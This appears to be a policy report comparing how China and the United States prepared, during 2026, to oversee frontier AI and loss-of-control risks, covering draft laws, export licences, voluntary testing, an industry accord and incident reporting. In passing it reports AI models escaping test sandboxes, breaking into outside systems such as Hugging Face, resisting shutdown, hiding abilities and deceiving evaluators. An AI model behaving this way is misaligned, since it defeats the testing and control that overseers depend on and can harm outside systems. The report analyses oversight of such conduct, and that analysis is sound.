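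The October guidelines from the Party leadership and the State Council aim to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". They include three elements that TC260 had listed a month earlier: monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. TC260 could only recommend them, whereas government agencies have to act on an instruction from the Party leadership and the State Council. Much of the document has other purposes. VOA reports that it also covers scientific research, industrial upgrading and data infrastructure, and discourages speculative or duplicate investment.

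Each of the three elements needs an institution to carry it out. Monitoring requires access to AI systems, and a warning system needs a threshold at which officials raise the alarm. In an emergency, an official needs the authority to order a company to stop a model, possibly before its release. The guidelines left the choice of agencies for later.

### The law in preparation

Chinese officials had already mentioned a broader AI law several times in 2026. Justice Minister He Rong said at the legislature's annual session that the government would speed up research on AI legislation that year, and Sun Xiaobo of the Foreign Ministry said much the same at a United Nations meeting in August. On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director in the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, explained what the law might contain.

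Wang said the government will speed up work on a "basic and comprehensive" AI law, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The law would draw on China's experience so far and support the rest of the legal system. Wang said the government will also complete narrower legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, and establish safety standards and ethical rules for AI's whole life cycle.

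It is unclear whether the law itself would cover AI models from development to use. Báo Mới and the South Korean broadcaster SBS report that it would, but Caixin uses the phrase "whole life cycle" to describe the standards and ethical rules. The difference matters because a law can impose penalties, while many Chinese standards are only recommendations. If the law covers only services offered to the public and a recommended standard covers the earlier stages, a laboratory's unreleased model will remain largely outside binding rules.

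Wang also said that developers and operators should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Neither Báo Mới nor SBS explains what would count as an incident, how quickly a company would have to report one, or to whom. Lawmakers will have to distinguish between telling a regulator and telling the public, because publishing a vulnerability before anyone has fixed it helps attackers. Without a clear definition of an incident, a company could also treat a model's escape from a sandbox as an ordinary test result and not report it.

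Several of the plans are meant to make compliance easier. Báo Mới reports that companies would get transition periods and detailed guidance. The government would also set up regulatory sandboxes for particular industries. Unlike the technical sandboxes used in testing, these let companies try out products under supervision, and the authorities tolerate some mistakes. According to OhmyNews, version 3.0 of the framework already includes plans for sandboxes with entry criteria and conditions for exemption from liability. Officials would review the rules regularly and revise any that were outdated. SBS cites Bloomberg's view that Beijing is seeking a balance, since it recognises that AI could escape control or help people carry out cyberattacks.

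China also intends to keep encouraging open AI development under its five-year plan to 2030. This helps Chinese models spread abroad, but it limits what a disclosure duty can achieve, because a developer that reports a dangerous flaw cannot fix the copies people already have.

None of the three news accounts gives a date for a draft. Caixin wrote on 4 November that China still had no unified national AI law. It also linked to an October report on an unofficial draft by scholars at Zhejiang University. The NDRC cannot pass laws, a power that belongs to the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee. The Standing Committee normally considers a bill at three sessions before voting, so even a draft published soon would probably take many months to become law.

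### What would make the guidance binding

None of these documents yet gives companies a new, directly enforceable duty to prevent loss of control. They differ in who could change that.

| Document | Force today | What would create an obligation |
|---|---|---|
| TC260's framework, version 3.0 | Guidance from a standards committee | The CAC adds its points to the filing test, or the state writes them into a mandatory standard or a law |
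| Joint guidelines on agents, May 2026 | Guidance from the CAC and other agencies | The CAC issues a regulation on agents; it can already act against an agent that breaks the rules for public services |
| TC260's practice guides on agents | Voluntary; the guide on development was a draft in September | A regulation or mandatory standard requires companies to follow them |
| The industry ministry's benchmark | A tool under construction | The ministry makes a good score a condition for approval or public contracts |
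| Party and State Council guidelines, October 2026 | An instruction to agencies, not to companies | The responsible agencies write rules and enforce them |
| NDRC announcement, November 2026 | A statement of plans | The legislature passes a law and names an enforcement agency |

China has turned technical guidance into a practical duty before, when a TC260 document became the basis of the filing test. The CAC could expand that test to check whether a model resists shutdown or hides its abilities, and it would not need to wait for a comprehensive law. SESEC reports that TC260 has invited experts to help develop another standard, on methods for grading AI applications, which would build on the five risk levels in version 2.0.

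A new filing test would apply only when a company was ready to offer a model to the public, after most of the training had finished. Regulators would need a new legal basis to require safety checks during training in every laboratory. They would also need evaluators who could recognise deception, which is much harder than marking answers to 1,000 questions.

### How far the preparation has gone

There is good evidence that Chinese officials take loss of control seriously. TC260 has revised its framework every September, describing the danger more concretely each time. Only two months after the Hugging Face intrusion, version 3.0 described models breaking into outside systems. The concern has also spread from a technical committee to the head of state and the planning agency, so it is harder to dismiss as the interest of a few specialists.

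China's AI safety institutions are much less developed than its policy texts. In *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (January 2026), CAICT, a state institute that had promised to help companies with testing, acknowledged that defences for AI safety were still exploratory, that testing was becoming harder and that traditional management methods fitted AI poorly. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research organisation, told Reuters, in remarks reproduced by VOA, that China lags behind the United States in evaluating catastrophic risks and that AI incidents in China may go unreported. Few Chinese developers publish safety results for their models, although some may test in private.

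China's centralised government might still act faster than these weaknesses suggest. In an emergency involving a public chatbot, the CAC could suspend the provider under its existing powers. But so far it has mostly acted against unfiled services and prohibited content, not models that bypass a test sandbox, as Moonshot's Kimi K3 did at Britain's AI Security Institute in August 2026.

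## China's draft export licences for advanced models

While the guidance on loss of control was still voluntary, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) moved to restrict companies' exports of advanced AI. On 16 October 2026, MOFCOM and the science ministry proposed 40 additions to the country's catalogue of controlled technologies in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), known in English as Announcement 48. Twenty-three of the additions concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The additions were still a proposal in early December, but the announcement's requirement that companies register before exporting any of the listed technologies took effect immediately.

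### Bans, licences and registration

The catalogue dates from 2001 and has two lists. Companies cannot export a prohibited technology, and they need a licence to export a restricted one (Xinhua, *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls*). According to ChinaTalk (2026), recent additions mostly concerned rare earths, magnets and battery materials, where China dominates world production. The catalogue has also covered some AI before. Beijing added algorithms in 2020, when Washington was threatening to ban TikTok unless it sold its American business to a US buyer (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026).

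Of the 23 new AI entries, the ministries would ban six and require licences for 17, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, sorts the bans into four groups:

- Technology that uses AI to write malicious code and disguise it from defences, if it meets certain thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems.
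- High-performance AI agents used in those same sensitive settings.
- Models offered as services after training on China's "core data", the most sensitive class of data in Chinese law.
- Highly accurate systems for verifying whether content is real or synthetic, where they deal with risks from data crossing China's borders.

The draft would require export licences for the core technology of the most advanced models, capable agents, tools that find software vulnerabilities, and methods for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips. It would also require them for some chip designs and software that translates Chinese and ethnic minority languages.

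A separate entry covers models trained on "important data", a class below core data. A company could avoid this entry if such data made up no more than 0.1% of the training data and did not substantially improve research on core technology in its field. The company would also have to take security measures and make sure the model did not reproduce the data. Publicly available data that anyone can lawfully obtain would not count. Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress that the control applies to the model, so a company might need a licence to send the weights abroad even if the original data never left China.

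Registration is a lighter duty than licensing. A company must register when it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or passes ownership or control of it to a foreign party. The ministry can add other cases by notice. Companies must also register exports that were under way on 16 October. To register, a company names the recipient and destination, describes the technology and its purpose, and estimates the value of the deal. The ministry mentions no safety tests in its summary of the form.

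According to ChinaTalk, the ministry had never combined draft additions with an interim registration system. ChinaTalk thinks Beijing wants better data on who exports what before it decides what to license. The form also covers exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases and to code that a company shares with its own foreign branches.

### What counts as an export

The ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it, according to the spokesperson's answers, which ITHome published in full. Foreign customers can use a model without it leaving China by sending questions to a Chinese company's server, in which case they receive only the model's answers. If they install the model on a server abroad, they receive its weights.

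| How a restricted model reaches people abroad | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Online access through an API, app or website | Not an export of the model |
| A lightweight version that runs on the user's own device | Not an export of the model |
| The Chinese provider runs the model on its own cloud abroad | An export, which may qualify for an automatic licence |
| Someone else runs the model on servers abroad | An export, which needs a licence |
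| The developer publishes the weights | An export, which may qualify for an automatic licence |

According to ChinaTalk, the ministry's entry on advanced models would cover finished weights, important checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, architecture designs, and methods that make training or use more efficient. A company could therefore need a licence to send its efficient training methods to a foreign partner even if it kept the model in China.

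Leaving online access unrestricted protects the companies' main source of foreign income. It also limits how far the controls can address misuse, because a foreign criminal could still use a restricted model through its website, although the provider can at least monitor such a user and close the account. Washington had gone further in June by asking Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models, according to KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026).

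### Which models need a licence

The core technology of a model would need a licence if the model met any one of three tests:

- Its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten on a measure such as performance or usage.

The Straits Times reports that the parameter and ranking tests apply to models trained on important data. Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat important data as a separate reason for control, so a model could need a licence even if its developer had used no such data.

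The compute threshold of 10^26 operations is the same as California's, and it appeared earlier in Biden's 2023 executive order. It suits American models better than Chinese ones. ChinaTalk, citing estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that no released Chinese model had reached the threshold by 20 October 2026. The largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold.

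Many Chinese models use relatively little compute for their size because of a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many smaller networks. The parameters used for a given token are called "active", and they can be a small fraction of the total. China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview, for example, has 285 billion parameters but activates only 17 billion, according to unwire.hk's *中國電信用華為晶片預訓練 Xing4.1-Preview 動用 8,192 顆* (2026).

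Consider a hypothetical model with 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active, trained on 36 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb C ≈ 6 × N × D, with only the active parameters counted as N, gives:

6 × (95 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 2 × 10^25 operations

The model does not meet the compute test. To reach 10^26 operations, its developer would have to train it on about 175 trillion tokens, nearly five times the actual number. Its core technology would still need a licence because the model has more than two trillion parameters. If all 2.4 trillion parameters were used for every token, the same training would take about 5 × 10^26 operations, and the model would meet both tests.

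The example's two sizes match those in the name of a real model, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. It is one of four Chinese models that ChinaTalk lists above two trillion parameters, along with Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. More will probably follow, since Alibaba said in September that it planned models with between five and ten trillion parameters.

Total parameters identify the leading Chinese models better than training compute does, but developers choose how many parameters a model has. ChinaTalk warns that a laboratory could keep a model just below two trillion. Such a model could still be more capable than a larger one. A model with 1.9 trillion parameters, 190 billion of them active, trained on the same 36 trillion tokens as the hypothetical model above, would take about twice as much compute and still fall below both numerical thresholds.

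The ranking test could catch a model like that, but it is the vaguest of the three. The draft refers to rankings by mainstream Chinese and foreign testing organisations and large industrial platforms, without naming any. The possible measures include overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety and training efficiency. Different rankings often disagree, and ChinaTalk points out that a top-ten place on one narrow measure might be enough. If so, a company could need a licence because its model scored well on safety.

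According to Akin, the ranking applies at the time of export, so the same model could need a licence one month and not the next. A model that nobody outside the company has tested may have no public ranking when its developer publishes the weights. The ranking test would therefore work better for models already in use, such as a popular closed model that a company wants to license to a foreign partner.

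### Open-weight releases

Chinese companies have won many of their foreign users by publishing model weights, so how the draft treats open releases matters more to them than any other part of it. The ministry would exempt technology already in the public domain through an open-source release or an academic paper. It also promises automatic licences or similar measures for new open-source releases of restricted technology. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes the ministry as saying that such exports could go ahead upon registration.

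Together, these concessions would still allow most open releases. A developer with a new model above the thresholds would apply, receive an automatic licence and publish. The published technology would then be in the public domain, and nobody would need a licence to export it again. The exemption also gives companies a reason to publish early, because, as ChinaTalk notes, a laboratory could avoid the licence altogether by publishing a large model before the rules become final.

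Akin describes the automatic licences as available only for restricted technology. A developer could not use one to publish a general-purpose model that fell under the ban on malicious-code technology. It is unclear whether the ban would apply to general-purpose models that happened to be good at cyberattacks or only to tools made for them. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, describes the ban as covering AI that is highly successful at running malicious code, escaping sandboxes and copying itself. If officials applied those criteria to general-purpose models, they would have a much stronger check on dangerous abilities than the filing test provides.

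Colville, an analyst at the Australian research institute ASPI, asks whether automatic licensing will be little more than paperwork or a new way to control open-source AI. Early evidence suggests it will be mostly paperwork. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* quotes a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster as saying that DeepSeek and MiniMax completed their registrations within six days of the announcement. This evidence is limited because it comes from state media, covers only two prominent companies, and concerns registration rather than licensing. Even an automatic licence would give officials a record of every major release and a procedure they could tighten later.

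Shivam (2026) writes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that Indian businesses building on DeepSeek's or Alibaba's models face uncertainty about future releases and commercial use. Copies they have already downloaded would keep working, but a developer might publish the next version late, offer it only online or keep it below two trillion parameters.

### The reversed Manus sale

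The registration duty also covers sales of whole companies. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI agent startup that had moved from China to Singapore. The commerce ministry reviewed the deal, and a security review led by the NDRC then forced the parties to reverse it. According to ChinaTalk, the rule on changes of ownership or control effectively writes the Manus decision into export law.

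The Chinese government had to use its powers over investment to stop the Manus sale. Under the revised catalogue, a similar buyer would need an export licence for any restricted technology involved, and ChinaTalk concludes that moving the company's headquarters abroad would not avoid the requirement. Startups would find it harder to develop a product in China, move to Singapore and sell to an American company. Founders who expect this might move before they have any technology worth controlling.

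The rules are less clear for smaller investments. National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) lists minority stakes and the meaning of "actual control" as open questions. For example, a foreign fund that buys 10% of a Chinese laboratory could still have power over important decisions through special voting rights. Companies have to judge for themselves whether to register. Akin warns that the list of technologies and the activities that require registration remain unsettled, even though the duty to register already applies.

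### Safety or technological advantage

The ministry presents the controls as a safety measure. Its spokesperson said that non-state actors or "malicious entities" could attack critical infrastructure using technology that generates malicious code, and that the controls would help keep AI under human control. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), an opinion piece by a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, makes the same case, arguing that the uncontrolled spread of advanced technology is the real danger and that most Chinese AI would remain free to export.

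Outside analysts see commercial and strategic motives as well. In a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors called the proposal "more than routine maintenance" because it covers three industries in which China has a growing advantage. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia, quoted by KSAT, said it could be a response to Western countries' own demands for sovereignty over important technologies. ChinaTalk classes the entries on frontier models, chips and computing clusters as mainly about protecting intellectual property, but notes that Xi Jinping said in 2020 that such protection was itself a matter of national security.

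Some entries in the draft fit the security reading and others fit the commercial one. The ban on malicious-code technology is plainly about security, and so is a ban in the biomedical section on techniques that make pathogens more dangerous. The entry on frontier models fits the commercial reading better, because a place among the ten most used or most efficiently trained models indicates commercial value rather than danger. The ministry also promises to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. That policy makes more sense for protecting a technological lead than for protecting security, since a model that can help someone attack a power grid is still dangerous after a better one appears.

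The generous treatment of open releases can fit the commercial reading, even though publishing weights gives away a valuable product, because companies that publish weights usually keep their training data and training code private. The draft would make it easy to publish the weights but require a licence to transfer the unpublished methods behind them. Chinese models could keep spreading abroad, while foreign competitors would still find it hard to learn how to build their successors.

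The ministry also promises extra help with exports that members of the World AI Cooperation Organization need for joint projects and training. Beijing could use licences to reward countries that adopt its approach to AI governance.

### From draft to rule

The comment period ended on 15 November with no immediate decision. On 1 December, *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), by the Korean law firm Yulchon, still described the additions as a draft whose final scope would depend on the comments. Two days later, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) also called them a proposal. The ministries have set no date for a revised catalogue to take effect, and the registration duty continues until one does.

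If the ministries adopt the draft, they could slow the spread of some dangerous technology. Officials could stop a company from selling an advanced hacking tool to a foreign buyer, or from transferring a closed model's weights to someone they do not trust. But the ministry has promised to make approval nearly automatic for open-weight models.

The controls would do even less to reduce risks inside China. A laboratory could train a model of any size, run it on its own servers and offer it to Chinese customers without an export licence. The commerce ministry would ask whether the model had deceived its evaluators or broken out of a sandbox only if the model's technology fell under one of the cyber entries and the laboratory wanted to send it abroad.

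## Voluntary federal oversight in the United States

American federal law, like China's draft export rules, lets laboratories train and run models of any size at home. The federal government asks them to accept voluntary tests and audits. President Trump set up this system in 2026 through an executive order in June, an agreement with six companies in September and a task force in October.

### Mythos and the order of 2 June

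The June order was a response to models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which can find flaws that software makers have overlooked for years. In April Anthropic announced that it would give Mythos only to selected partners, so that they could strengthen their defences before the technology became widely available, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The partners included large technology companies and banks. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic announced another 150 partners on the day Trump signed the order. Anthropic was deciding for itself who got early access, and the order offered the government a part in such decisions.

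An earlier draft of the order would have asked developers for 90 days' access to a model before release. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but cancelled the ceremony a few hours beforehand. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not "want to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead". Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, writes that Trump reportedly changed his mind after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. Politico published the 90-day draft the next day, according to PPC Land (2026). The version that Trump signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days but kept much of the rest.

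PBS describes the May version, which had the longer review period, as a voluntary collaboration too, so any company could have declined the review that Trump rejected as an obstacle. His objection makes more sense if companies would find it hard to refuse a request from the White House.

### How the testing is meant to work

The White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) defines the models it covers by their hacking ability. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the agency that protects civilian government networks, must develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities. They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director then decides which models qualify.

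A threshold based on hacking ability measures danger more directly than the threshold of 10^26 training operations in state laws and congressional bills, because it could cover a model that was trained with little compute but is good at hacking. But outsiders cannot check the threshold because it is classified, and agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". A model that could help someone design a pathogen would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking.

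A developer that takes part can do three things:

- It can ask the government whether a model it is developing counts as covered.
- It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
- It can choose those partners together with the government, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, get early access.

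The order places the 30-day review before even the trusted partners receive the model, although news reports usually describe it as a period before public release, as Sheehan does. The difference is large for a model like Mythos, because a review timed to the public release could begin months after the partners had started using it.

Each of these steps requires the developer's consent. The order also bars interpreting any of this as authority for a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. By contrast, Biden's revoked order required some reporting.

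The order does not mention CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, and gives CAISI's parent agency, NIST, only a consulting role. CAISI tests unreleased models under its own agreements with developers. It had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their agreements to fit the priorities of Trump's AI Action Plan. Both outlets said that every major American frontier laboratory was participating, although Meta was not among the five companies they named.

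The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thought the order might build on CAISI's evaluations, since much of the government's technical expertise is there. If it does not, the NSA will have to develop similar expertise, and a developer may have to give the same model to two groups of testers.

### What the agencies delivered

The order set deadlines of 30 and 60 days, which fell on 2 July and 1 August.

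| Deadline | Responsible body | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 2 July | Pentagon and the Committee on National Security Systems | Give priority to defending military and national security systems |
| 2 July | Homeland Security, through CISA | Issue binding directives on the defence of civilian agencies and widen access to defensive tools |
| 2 July | Treasury, with other agencies | Form a clearinghouse with industry to find software flaws and coordinate repairs |
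| 2 July | Office of Management and Budget | Look for grant money for AI that detects vulnerabilities |
| 1 August | Office of Personnel Management | Expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists |
| 1 August | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Develop the classified tests and the voluntary framework for developers |

The directives bind government agencies, not AI companies. It is unclear whether the agencies finished the July tasks on time. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the framework for developers met its deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents. On 4 August officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Forlini (2026) reported that day that the White House had no plans to publish it, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that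 it was still secret on 10 September.

Most of what is known about the framework therefore comes from unnamed sources. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, cites reports that it covers closed models that are state of the art and present a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told her that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Officials from several agencies would review each model, which companies should submit when it is nearly ready for launch.

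The reported framework seems to leave out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most, even though nobody can recall them after release. The review also comes too late to catch problems that arise while a company uses a nearly finished model internally, which could go on for months. OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face in July involved an unreleased model. Nolan cites an Axios report that employees would have limited access to a model during the review, but this would reduce internal use for 30 days at most.

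On 9 September, 28 groups that seldom agree, including the free-market Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress, criticised the secrecy and asked Trump to publish the framework. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), accepted that he might withhold some parts for security reasons. But it argued that a framework known only to the largest companies could favour their models, and that Congress needed to see it before writing a law.

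Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market research group that signed the letter, called the process a "de facto licensing regime". The term seems too strong for an order that forbids mandatory licensing. But customers may come to prefer models that the government has reviewed, and developers of open-weight models told Nolan they did not know whether they could submit theirs.

### The accord of 29 September

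The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers much more of a model's lifecycle than the June review does. Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign it. Over the summer, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which their models reached external systems during tests.

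The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the document, whose formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", at length. Each company promised four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
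- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The first promise covers unintended hacking and monitoring during training, neither of which is part of China's filing test. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* points out that the accord created no new regulatory requirements. It also has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories wrote that it might make sense "over time" to turn the measures into law.

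The third layer is weaker than it sounds because an auditor who checks whether controls are "operating as intended" compares them with the company's own intentions. If a laboratory decided to review only one in every thousand of its agents' actions during training, and did so, an auditor could confirm that the control works as intended. To judge whether the control is adequate, the auditor would need an outside standard, and the signatories have so far agreed only to meet regularly and develop one.

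Those meetings carry a legal risk. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the American law firm Crowell & Moring, warns that competitors who set standards together may face antitrust claims. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development. The firm also notes that Biden obtained similar voluntary commitments from AI companies in July and September 2023.

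Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, sees the accord as a step toward a standard for self-regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) calls it positive in many ways but cautions that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

The companies' leaders met government officials in early December, and iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report, says they committed to having internal teams and outside auditors in place by the end of 2026. According to the White House, the companies want the board committees to meet by 31 January 2027 and assess compliance with the accord. These dates make it possible to check whether a company has set up its team, auditor and committee on time. It will be harder to learn what the auditors find, because reports from the four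 layers go to the board and not to the public or a government agency.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, five days after the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Its members also include Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, adds the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries, and David Sacks, who had reportedly lobbied against the May draft. The commerce secretary, whose department contains CAISI, does not appear in either account.

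The Force coordinates federal policy and consults companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. It is also working on separate plans for responding to incidents and protecting critical infrastructure. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and the federal role. Counted from the announcement, that period ends on 1 February 2027, one day after the deadline for the companies' board committees to meet. The Force will therefore have little evidence about how well the audits work when it recommends whether the federal government should do more.

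The Force has already told laboratories to report incidents in which their models misbehave. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The Force has no regulatory power, so any punishment would have to come from an agency that has it. Several of the Force's members run such agencies, which gives its requests more weight than its formal powers suggest.

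Michael, the Force's vice chair, argues that existing laws are enough. On 4 November he promised that "in the next week or two" the Force would list all the laws and regulations that apply to American AI laboratories, according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. He wanted to give the public confidence in the companies and warned that otherwise the 535 members of Congress might write a rule that "could kill the industry". The two weeks ended on 18 November, and it is unclear whether the Force has published the list.

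Michael told the technology news site The Information that the existing laws were "more than enough", according to Infobae's *El Pentágono dará a conocer qué leyes rigen a los laboratorios* (2026). He based this on his own reading and on what Ferguson had told him. Without a list of those laws, nobody outside the government can check whether any of them requires a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities or to stop training one that escapes its test environment.

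### The FTC inquiry and other existing powers

Federal agencies can already punish some failures by AI companies, mostly after the fact. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and unlike the Force and CAISI, it can compel a company to produce documents and testimony. On 30 September, the day after the accord, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. The investigation could give the government information that the companies did not volunteer, though it does not establish that any of them broke the law.

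The accord may have made the FTC's job easier. *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, Arnold & Porter, explains that regulators or private parties could bring deception claims against a company that fails to keep a public commitment. The Securities and Exchange Commission could also act against a publicly traded company if the broken commitment amounts to a material misrepresentation to investors. A laboratory that advertised independent audits and never commissioned any would be an obvious target.

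The FTC would have a harder case against a company that described its weak safeguards honestly. It would have to show that the company had acted unfairly, which requires substantial injury to consumers that they could not reasonably avoid and that benefits did not outweigh. A dangerous experiment inside a laboratory may injure nobody until it goes badly wrong. The FTC can usually seek a fine only after a company has broken a specific rule or an earlier order, so a first case would often end with the company promising to improve its conduct, without a fine.

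Criminal law has a similar gap. The June order directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers, and the Justice Department now has a task force to coordinate such cases. But the main federal law against hacking mostly concerns intentional access, so it fits a criminal who directs an agent to steal data much better than a laboratory whose model breaks out of a test without anyone asking it to.

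The accord could also gain force through private law. Arnold & Porter expects that customers may write the accord's four layers into contracts, insurers may ask about them, and courts may treat them as evidence of what reasonable care requires. This could affect companies that never signed, since the signatories called on every company that trains and deploys frontier models to adopt the same measures.

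### Whether voluntary oversight is enough

The best argument for the voluntary approach is speed. The government had a testing framework two months after the June order, and the companies have promised to have outside auditors three months after the accord. Illinois will not require annual audits until 2028. Agencies can also change a classified threshold when models improve, without waiting for legislators to amend a statute.

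Voluntary testing also lets the government learn before it writes rules. Sheehan says CAISI has technically skilled staff who have worked directly with OpenAI and Anthropic on sophisticated tests, and he wants the government to expand this kind of contact. Chinese regulators also became more competent through years of meetings with companies, but those companies had to attend if they wanted to launch a public service.

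Critics doubt that companies will regulate themselves strictly when doing so costs them money. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said companies "cannot be trusted to do the right thing voluntarily". Senator Bernie Sanders said the June order did "almost nothing to protect Americans" and called on Congress to act, according to California Insider. Senator Mark Warner welcomed the order but complained that the administration was redoing something it had "hastily dismantled" a year earlier, according to Newsday.

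These critics have good reason to worry about the September accord. Each company designs its own controls, selects its own auditor and appoints the directors who read the auditor's report. Independent auditors can be useful even so, as they are in corporate finance, but financial auditors follow common standards and the law punishes companies that mislead them. California has begun to build part of such a system for AI with a law on validating auditors, which Crowell & Moring compares to the accord's third layer.

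A signatory that refused to hire an auditor by the end of the year would face no fine under the accord, and none of the accord's four layers assigns an outside body to declare a breach. The FTC could accuse the company of deception if it still claimed to be complying, but this would be much harder if the company had openly withdrawn, because customers would know it had left the accord. A company that declined the 30-day review in the June order would also face no penalty.

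The government would still have ways to press the company. It is a large customer, and Michael says about 1.7 million of the Pentagon's 3.5 million employees use AI. The Pentagon has also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can lead to a company losing government business. Anthropic is contesting the designation in court. Michael believes the government can also use export controls against companies that do not cooperate. He claims it imposed them on Anthropic two hours after the company refused to withdraw a model whose safeguards someone had broken, although Infobae notes that nobody has independently confirmed his account.

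A company deciding whether to refuse would have to take these powers seriously, so federal oversight is less voluntary than the order and the accord imply. It is also less predictable than oversight under a statute, because officials can choose when to use export controls and against whom. Under a statute, companies would know in advance what they must do and the consequences of not doing it.

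## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order ruling out mandatory licences for AI models. But ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before giving any foreign national access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone. The department withdrew the requirement after 18 days.

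### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they were the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was for the general public. Its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests or answers that look dangerous. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that fewer harmful ones would get through.

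The US government knew about the release in advance. Anthropic had spent weeks testing Fable 5's safeguards with American officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the launch (Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

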